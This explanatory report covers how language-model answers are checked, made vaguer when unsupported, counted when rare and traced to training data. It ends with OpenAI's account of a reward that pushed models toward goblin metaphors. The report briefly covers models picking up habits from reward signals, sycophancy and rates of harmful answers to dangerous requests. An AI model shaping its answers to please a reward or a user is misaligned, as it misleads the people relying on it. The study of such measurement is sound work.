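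The choice of checker also affects which kind of error is more common. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests on scientific claims, Qwen3 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 33.7% of the claims that the evidence supported. Mistral tended to err in the other direction and marked 57 of the 152 contradicted claims as supported, compared with 2 for Qwen3. A user who checked the minimum-wage answer with Mistral might be wrongly reassured, while one who used Qwen3 might come to doubt genuine research.

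Checkers also have trouble distinguishing contradiction from silence. *LLMpedia* (2026), the paper about the machine-written encyclopedia, describes a test in which people reviewed 99 verdicts from a language model, 33 of each kind, and counted only 24 claims as refuted. They often disagreed with the model about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just failed to mention it. Invented studies raise this difficulty because nobody publishes a paper to report that a particular study, such as a 2016 study of 14 counties, doesn't exist.

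Most of these tests used material far from political controversy. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) comes closer, because it tested language models on real-world claims that fact-checkers had judged. The models made more errors on claims presented as facts than on those presented as opinions. The paper also cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT correctly judged 72% of 12,000 political claims.

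### When reliable sources conflict

When a checker finds good sources on both sides of a contested question, it should first make sure that they really disagree. One paper may examine teenagers after a large rise and another all workers after a small one, and both could be right. One source may also be out of date, as the old height of Mount Bartle Frere was after the 2016 survey.

The number of sources on each side can mislead, because ten news stories about one paper are one piece of evidence. Hobbs and Hinson's system therefore counts evidence with a shared origin only once. A review that weighs many studies by their quality deserves more trust than a count of headlines.

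If the conflict remains, the checker should leave the general claim undecided. It can still mark both "this paper estimates a 3.5% fall" and "that paper finds no clear effect" as supported. An honest answer could then report both findings with their sources or give the range, though "between no effect and a 3.5% fall" doesn't tell the reader whether most estimates lie near one end.

### Three methods for broadening a claim

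When the evidence doesn't support a claim as worded, a system can delete the claim or replace it with a broader one. Three recent methods automate the replacement, differing mainly in how they identify claims that are too specific.

#### Conformal linguistic calibration

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, sample 100 answers to a question from a model and use a language model to group them by meaning. They start with the largest group and add others in order of similarity. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, for example, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. At each stage, a language model writes a claim that covers every answer included so far and, ideally, no others.

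The decision rule is a setting $\lambda$, the number of the 100 answers that the claim must cover. To choose it, Jiang and colleagues use calibration questions with known answers. For each possible $\lambda$, they test whether the error rate $R(\lambda)$ could be above a chosen limit $\epsilon$, and keep only settings that pass. This gives the guarantee

$$P\big(R(\lambda) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

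where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk that the calibration questions were misleading. The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. It limits the average error rate and says nothing about any particular answer.

They tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, using half of each set for calibration. Accuracy rose as the claims became broader, and on the other half of each set it stayed within the guaranteed range. They also trained a model to broaden claims directly. Its rewrites made biographies more factually accurate, although its training examples included none.

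For the minimum-wage question, this method would start from "the evidence is mixed", because that is the most common answer. It would replace the stray answer rather than broaden it, and it could replace a correct minority finding in the same way.

#### Selective abstraction

Goren and colleagues' method, selective abstraction, broadens uncertain claims in a single long answer. It uses only the request, the model's draft and a confidence threshold. The model splits its draft into claims and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 100. For every claim below the threshold, it writes a series of increasingly broad versions, such as "March 3, 1920", "March 1920", "1920" and "the 1920s", and rates those too. The software keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies. The model then turns the remaining claims back into prose. The researchers checked 582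 of these broadening steps by hand and found that 96.2% were valid.

The researchers tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. At each threshold, they measured the share of claims that Wikipedia didn't support and the share of the original information that remained. On a summary measure that averages the error rate over different amounts of retained information, broadening claims beat deleting them by 20.7% for biographies and 13.2% for the other questions. Simply telling a model to answer at a level of detail that fitted its uncertainty worked less well, with an error rate on biographies 12 percentage points higher for the same amount of information.

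Before editing, 69.8% of the claims in gpt-oss-20b's biography of film director George Cukor were unsupported. At a threshold of 98, this fell to 16.7%, but only 17.9% of the information remained.

To meet a target error rate $\alpha$, the researchers find the lowest threshold at which each of $n$ calibration claims comes out correct. They sort these thresholds and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 999 claims and a target of 10%, that is the 900th. The resulting threshold $\hat\theta$ satisfies

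$$P\big(|R(\hat\theta)-\alpha| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where the margin $\epsilon$ depends on $n$, $\alpha$ and the accepted chance of failure $\delta$. In the experiments, error rates were close to their targets on average.

The proof assumes that the calibration claims and new claims are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. This is doubtful for claims from the same answer, since they concern the same subject and one error can lead to another. A claim also counts as "correct" if the Wikipedia checker found support for it, and the checker makes mistakes. In a test on 500 hand-labelled claims, about 92% of the claims it accepted were supported, and it accepted about 90% of the supported ones.

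#### Claim-level specificity control

Selective abstraction relies on the model's confidence, which could be high for a false claim. Huang and colleagues (the 2026 group that studied overcommitted claims, not the 2022 Wikidata group) rely on evidence instead. They start with a draft, the available evidence, and one broader version of each claim. A program scores how well the evidence supports each version. The system keeps the original claim if its score passes one threshold, uses the broader version if its score passes a second threshold, and omits the claim if neither passes.

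They set the thresholds with separate calibration data. For each pair of thresholds, they calculate a 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unsupported claims in the output, and reject the pair if the limit is 10% or more. They then choose the remaining pair with the highest total score. A supported claim scores 1 in its original form and 0.6 in its broader form, an omitted claim scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores −1.

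The main test used the GPT-5.4 drafts mentioned earlier, which answered factual prompts from the LongFact collection:

| Policy | Remaining claims with support | Specificity kept | Specificity kept and supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Withhold doubtful answers entirely | 98.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 92.5% | 91.3% | 0.902 |
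| Broaden, with fixed thresholds | 99.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 0.852 |
| Broaden, with calibrated thresholds | 98.7% | 93.8% | 92.6% | 0.913 |

Broadening with calibrated thresholds performed best, but only slightly better than deletion. Calibrated thresholds again preserved much more detail than fixed ones in three smaller tests, two on HotpotQA questions and one with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Huang and colleagues do not claim a full statistical guarantee, because they use the same calibration data to test many pairs of thresholds and choose among them. They also treat claims as independent when calculating the confidence limit. The 10% limit may have made little difference in the main test because the share of unsupported claims in the unedited drafts was already below it.

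### The objection from vagueness

A system can avoid errors by saying almost nothing. Under the grading instructions in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, "Something" counts as correct when the answer is "Lion", and so does "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A program that replied "something" to every suitable question would have near-perfect accuracy, and the statistical guarantee would hold for it too.

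The same caution applies to the paper's claim that a small model became more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. GPT-4o's published score of 38.2% came from stricter grading, so if the comparison uses that score, the two models were graded by different standards.

The methods sometimes produce empty statements. The rewriting model was told to broaden a claim until it was "confident" the claim was true, and it changed an exact birthday to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The most heavily edited biography of George Cukor ends with the statement that he "was an older adult" at the end of his life.

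Huang and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness could make a weak system look trustworthy, so they report support together with how much specificity remains and how much of it is supported. This catches the crudest cases, such as a system that always said "something". It would have excellent support and almost no specificity, and anyone who saw both figures would notice. In the table above, withholding whole answers scores well in the first column and poorly in the next two.

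Reporting both figures doesn't show whether the remaining detail is what a reader needs. Huang and colleagues give every broader claim 0.6 points, whether it has lost a minor date or the main finding. In Goren and colleagues' study, judges generally found the edited, less specific answers more useful, but not for every model. In 100 comparisons judged by language models, the edited version won 58 times, lost 21 times and tied 21 times. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, it won only 3 of 20 and lost 12. In many of those losses, the judges found the two versions about equally correct, and the original had more detail or better organisation.

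### Whether anyone has tested these methods on contested topics

None of the three papers reports a scored test on contested questions. Jiang and colleagues use the question of who is the best football player of all time only as an example in their instructions to the rewriting model. Goren and colleagues include an unscored example about whether it is ever right to judge people mainly by their intentions. At a threshold of 90, the original answer's recommendation of "a balanced view that weighs both intention and outcome" became "a consideration that weighs relevant factors", which is no longer a view about intentions.

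Goren and colleagues point out that a proper test would need a definition of error for questions without a correct answer. A more limited test could score only checkable claims, such as those about whether a study exists and what it found.

Even then, broadening could hide an invented source. The stray answer's "a 2016 study of 14 counties found a 3.7% fall" might become "a study found a fall in teenage employment". That could well be true, but only because of other studies, and the reader would never learn that the original citation was false. If nobody can find a source, it would be more honest to delete the citation and say so than to make it vaguer.

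## Counting rare answers and tracing one to its cause

The stray minimum-wage answer appeared once in twenty tries, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 25% (the 95% confidence interval). Measuring the rate more precisely takes more samples, while finding out where the answer came from requires different experiments.

### How many tries it takes

The formula for the chance of at least one unusual token in a long answer also works for repeated tries. If an answer has probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$:

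| Tries | Answer with a 5% chance | Answer with a 1% chance | Answer with a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about $3/p$ tries for a 95% chance of at least one sighting.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the rate when no stray answers appear. If 300 tries produce none, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, because at any higher rate, 300 tries would produce no stray answers less than 5% of the time. With only ten tries, the same confidence level rules out only rates above about 26%.

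It is easy to confuse the chance of a sighting with the expected number of sightings. At a rate of one in a million, a million requests will produce one sighting on average, but the chance of at least one is 63%. (A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* treats the two as equal.)

This assumes that every request is equally likely to get a stray answer. A serving fault that affects one user for an afternoon breaks that assumption, so spreading the requests over several days is safer.

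A model can appear less safe when more of its answers are sampled. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Phi-4 went from 1% to 27%.

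A language model judged which answers were harmful, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would wrongly flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests. The increase is probably real, because the same judge found far fewer harmful answers from some models than from others, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### Why a screenshot says little about frequency

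Suppose each answer has a 0.1% chance of being an outlier, and someone asks a model 1,000 different questions ten times each. The 10,000 answers will include about ten outliers, nearly all on different questions. If that person posts a genuine screenshot of one outlier, the model's outlier rate on that question will usually be one in ten. That is a hundred times the true rate, because the person chose the question after seeing the answers.

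Ordinary use has the same effect, even when nobody is looking for outliers. People send language models billions of requests a day. If one answer in a million were bizarre, a billion answers would include about a thousand bizarre ones, more than enough to keep screenshots circulating. An authentic screenshot of a whole conversation shows that a model can give such an answer, but not how often it does, because the ordinary answers that nobody posted aren't counted.

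Choosing the definition of an outlier after reading the answers causes a similar problem, because someone looking for something odd will find it. In twenty answers about the minimum wage, for example, one may be the only one to mention Seattle, another the only one with a table, and a third the only one to recommend a tax credit.

### A fair count

A fair test fixes the definition first and uses new answers for the count. For the minimum-wage example, it might go like this:

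1. Write down what counts as an outlier, such as "gives a numerical effect and attributes it to a study that two people, searching separately, cannot find".
2. Choose the question, model version, settings and number of requests in advance. A tester who stops as soon as a stray answer appears will tend to overestimate the rate.
3. Collect the answers in fresh conversations, and leave the original twenty out of the count.
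4. Check every answer that the software flags by hand, along with a random selection of those it doesn't flag.
5. Report the number of outliers, the number of answers and a confidence interval.

If 12 of 600 new answers met the definition, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 3.5%. The hand check in step 4 matters because false alarms can easily outnumber outliers this rare, as they can with the detectors and checkers above.

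The result would apply only to that question. To estimate a rate for contested questions in general, the tester would have to pick questions at random from a list made beforehand. The tester would also have to keep the results from repeated runs of each question separate, because a pooled rate can hide a few questions that get the same answer every time.

### Estimating rates too low to count

A few hundred requests are enough to see an answer that has a 1% chance of appearing. If the chance is one in a million, a tester would need about three million requests to be 95% sure of seeing the answer even once. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such low rates from far fewer samples, though the methods don't all measure the same thing.

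#### One question asked many times

The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* comes closest to the minimum-wage case, because it keeps the question fixed and estimates how often a certain kind of answer would appear. It uses importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. The researchers draw $k$ answers from an altered copy of the model that gives the rare kind of answer more often, then correct for the alteration:

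$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the original model's probability for answer $x_i$, $q(x_i)$ is the altered copy's, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is of the rare kind and 0 otherwise. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a rare answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an occurrence.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also applied the method to hallucination and to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The method requires altering the model and reading the token probabilities of both versions, so outsiders could not use it on most commercial assistants. The estimate is also likely to be too low if the altered copy rarely produces some form of the answer that the original can give.

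The researchers found that harmless-looking changes to the wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If the same is true of unsupported figures, a precise rate for one wording of the minimum-wage question would be a poor predictor of the rate for another.

#### Many questions and the worst of them

Developers may want to know how bad the worst case will be among far more requests than they can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model's answer to that request will show the behaviour in question. If $n$ requests have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and each gets one answer, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

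$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the earlier formula with a different probability for each request. The requests with the highest probabilities often contribute most of the risk, and a small test will probably miss them. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast them with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

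$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi + b$$

The line gives the score that about one request in $n$ should exceed. It implies that $-\log p$ for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

For example, suppose a tester tries 1,000 wordings of the minimum-wage question. In the top 1% of wordings, the chance of an invented study is at least 0.1%, and in the top 0.1% (a single wording) it is 1%. The value of $-\log p$ has gone from 6.9 to 4.6, so it has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst of 10,000 wordings should have a chance of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. (These figures are invented, and two points are fewer than the method would use.)

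In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the worst-case risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. But a simpler method that assumed a bell curve for the scores had larger errors, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

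The forecasts assume that future requests will be like the tested ones, only more numerous. That may not hold if a news story prompts thousands of people to ask about the minimum wage in a new way. The result also depends on which requests happened to be in the test, because each line is based on only ten scores. The researchers never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many requests as they tested.

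#### Random inputs and a single token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even lower probabilities in a much simpler setting. They fed random strings of tokens to very small models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a model would output a particular token. The models always output the most probable token, so all the randomness came from the input.

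The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000. With so few inputs, ordinary sampling would nearly always find no target tokens, and could not distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

The researchers compared importance sampling, applied to the inputs, with activation extrapolation, which uses the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would reach the region that produces the target token. The best version of activation extrapolation splits each of about 65,000 sets of activations into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial examples, but it treats the two parts as independent, which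 they may not be.

Importance sampling did better overall, but it can fail when inputs that trigger the token are very hard to find. Activation extrapolation does not need to find such an input.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested another method on the same small models. It breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of more likely steps:

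$$P(\text{event}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{reach level } k \mid \text{reached level } k-1)$$

The software sets a series of levels that measure how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It starts with a large set of activations, keeps those that reach the first level, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the process until some reach the last level. It then multiplies the shares that passed each level to estimate how often the target token would be the top choice. If 10% pass at each of six levels, the estimate is one in a million.

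The estimates were less biased than those from recombining activations, which tended to be too high, but they were more scattered. Which method is better depends on which errors matter more. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better with two of the three models and roughly as well with the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The new method also assumes that a fitted statistical distribution describes the activations well, and the researchers traced some severe underestimates to places where it did not.

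Neither study yet provides much evidence about invented sources in answers several paragraphs long. The methods require the answer to be a single token, and they assume that the tokens in a question are chosen independently, which is not true of real questions.

### Tracing one answer

A count does not explain why an answer appeared. To investigate one answer, a tester can work through these steps, in roughly this order:

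1. **Save everything.** This includes the exact question, earlier messages, system prompt, stored memory, retrieved pages, model version, temperature, top-p cutoff and time. Some of it may be impossible to recover a week later.
2. **Repeat the request unchanged.** The results show how often the answer recurs and whether its details stay the same.
3. **Resample from successive points in the answer,** as in the experiments on branching tokens.
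4. **Remove one element of the context at a time.** This could be a memory, a retrieved page or an earlier message.
5. **Compare model versions.** Where developers have released saved copies from different stages of training, the tester can see at which stage the behaviour appeared.
6. **Search the training text,** if it is public.

For the third step, suppose 5% of complete answers about the minimum wage cite a study that nobody can find, and 90% do after the words "A 10% rise cuts". The tester would then know which words mattered, but not why the model gave that opening a 5% chance.

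Testing whether a piece of context causes a rare answer by removing it takes many requests. Suppose the assistant had stored a note that the user likes exact figures, and the tester deletes it and sees no stray answers in 20 new tries. If the rate were still 5%, there would be a 36% chance of seeing none. The tester would need 59 tries without a stray answer to bring that chance below 5%. A better test compares two large sets of requests collected over the same period. If 500 requests with the note produced 25 stray answers and 500 without it produced 4, the note would almost certainly matter.

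Sometimes either of two elements is enough to produce the effect, so removing only one changes nothing. For example, a retrieved campaign page and an earlier message might both contain the same percentage. The tester should therefore also start from the bare question and add the elements back one by one.

A user of a commercial assistant can carry out only part of this procedure, because they normally can't see the system prompt or hidden reasoning and may not be able to make the model continue from a partial answer. The company can carry out all of it, including the search of the training text.

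### Searching the training text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training text of its OLMo models, so it can be searched directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with all of that text, 4.6 trillion tokens from 3.2 billion documents, in about 4.5 seconds.

The search is fast because it uses an index prepared in advance, which sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find the longest match for a phrase, the software looks up where the phrase would belong in this order and checks its two neighbours. It repeats this starting from every point in the answer and keeps the longest matching passages. It then selects those made up of the least common words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many significant words they share with the question and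 answer.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words on web pages. A user could open a page and judge whether it was trustworthy. But the highest-ranked document was often only partly relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, a human expert gave the first document an average of 1.90 and the first five 1.43. The tool was using an earlier version of its settings for this test.

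Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. A match shows that the words were available to the model. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, because hundreds of others contain the same fact in different words. The match could also be a stock phrase such as "According to a 2016 study", which must appear in many documents that have nothing to do with the minimum wage.

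The lack of a match also doesn't show that the model invented a claim. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which the names of variables and functions had changed. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Every changed name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. Paraphrasing a sentence about employment would presumably have the same effect.

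OLMoTrace does not allow a full stop inside a match, which keeps matches within one sentence. If applied literally, that rule would also split "3.7%" at the decimal point, so anyone looking for the source of a percentage should search for the figure separately, together with words such as "teenage employment".

### Estimating which passages mattered

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's prediction would change if developers removed one passage from the training text and trained the model again. Actually retraining the model for every passage would be impossibly expensive, so the method uses a formula:

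$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$L(z)$ is the model's loss on training passage $z$, and $L(z')$ is its loss on the answer under investigation. Each gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest. $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The score is positive if learning the passage moved the parameters in a direction that also made the answer more likely.

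The passages with the highest influence scores often differ from the ones a person would expect. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of the method to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages it had learned from. An ordinary word search was better than this method at finding passages that stated a fact. But training the model for one more step on a passage from the word search raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.83 percentage points on average, compared with 2.11 points for a passage with a high influence score.

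Chang and colleagues also examined 1,592 questions that the model answered wrongly. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the ten most influential passages stated the model's answer, and many of these answers were defensible. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian". Far more of the influential passages only partly matched the question. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" over and over.

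This suggests that the passages that influenced the stray minimum-wage answer might include tables of teenage employment or newspaper stories about other county studies. There may be no page that contains the claim.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by retraining models. They trained small models with and without the sentences that linked two names, such as Paris and France, and selected facts that only the model with those sentences had learned. They then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. In one collection of text, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained both names, and in Wikipedia at most 26% did. With one version of the method on Wikipedia, 66% contained only one of the names. The method did better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% for one pattern.

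Removing every obvious source of a claim from the training text may not stop a model from making the claim. On facts that the text reasonably supported, the models trained on the full text got 18.8% right in one collection and 20.5% in the other. Retraining without the linking sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.7 and 3.2 points. The retrained models could still answer most of the questions that the full models got right, perhaps by guessing from related facts, since each question offered a limited list of answers. The researchers may also have missed sentences that used other names for the same things.

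Sindlinger and colleagues describe weaknesses in the formula. It assumes that training has settled at a point where the loss can't fall further, which is rarely true of language models. It also estimates the effect of removing only one passage at a time. If forty pages repeat a false percentage, removing any one of them might change nothing, even though together they caused the answer.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the method performed poorly on a range of tasks, and suggested that earlier successes owed more to the choice of case studies than to accurate calculation. Retraining gives more convincing evidence but takes a lot of computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, checking the results by retraining took about 5,700 hours on graphics chips. For a leading commercial model, even one retraining run to explain one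 odd answer would be impractical.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

A company can sometimes trace a model's habit to a stage of training without identifying any single passage that caused it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The account is the company's own and concerns a verbal habit rather than a disputed claim, but few public investigations trace an odd output so far back.

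OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was too familiar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time. It doesn't give the original rates, so the increases don't show how often a typical user would have seen either word.

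The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT was "Nerdy", which accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

Part of the difference came from that personality's system prompt, which included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the prompt had no instruction to mention goblins, and the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening it.

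OpenAI then audited its rewards. With help from Codex, its programming assistant, it compared answers the model had generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

This comparison is stronger evidence than the figures for the personality alone because it holds the task constant. It doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or a playful style that often included them, but training would make the creatures more common either way.

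The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins were also appearing without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions over the course of training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had carried over from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour, and described a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
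2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the word.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, which supported the fourth step. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI does not report comparing models trained with and without the reward, which would have been the most direct test of the whole explanation.

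OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often afterward. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training before the cause was found. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. This is consistent with the habit having entered the model through its training data and no longer depending on the prompt. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the goblins.

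OpenAI could investigate invented studies the same way, by comparing settings, auditing rewards and searching the fine-tuning data. Counting them would be harder. A word search can find every "goblin", but a model that invents studies may cite a study of 14 counties in one answer and one of 22 school districts in the next. OpenAI would have to search for a type of claim and check whether each cited study existed before it could tell whether a reward favoured the invented ones.
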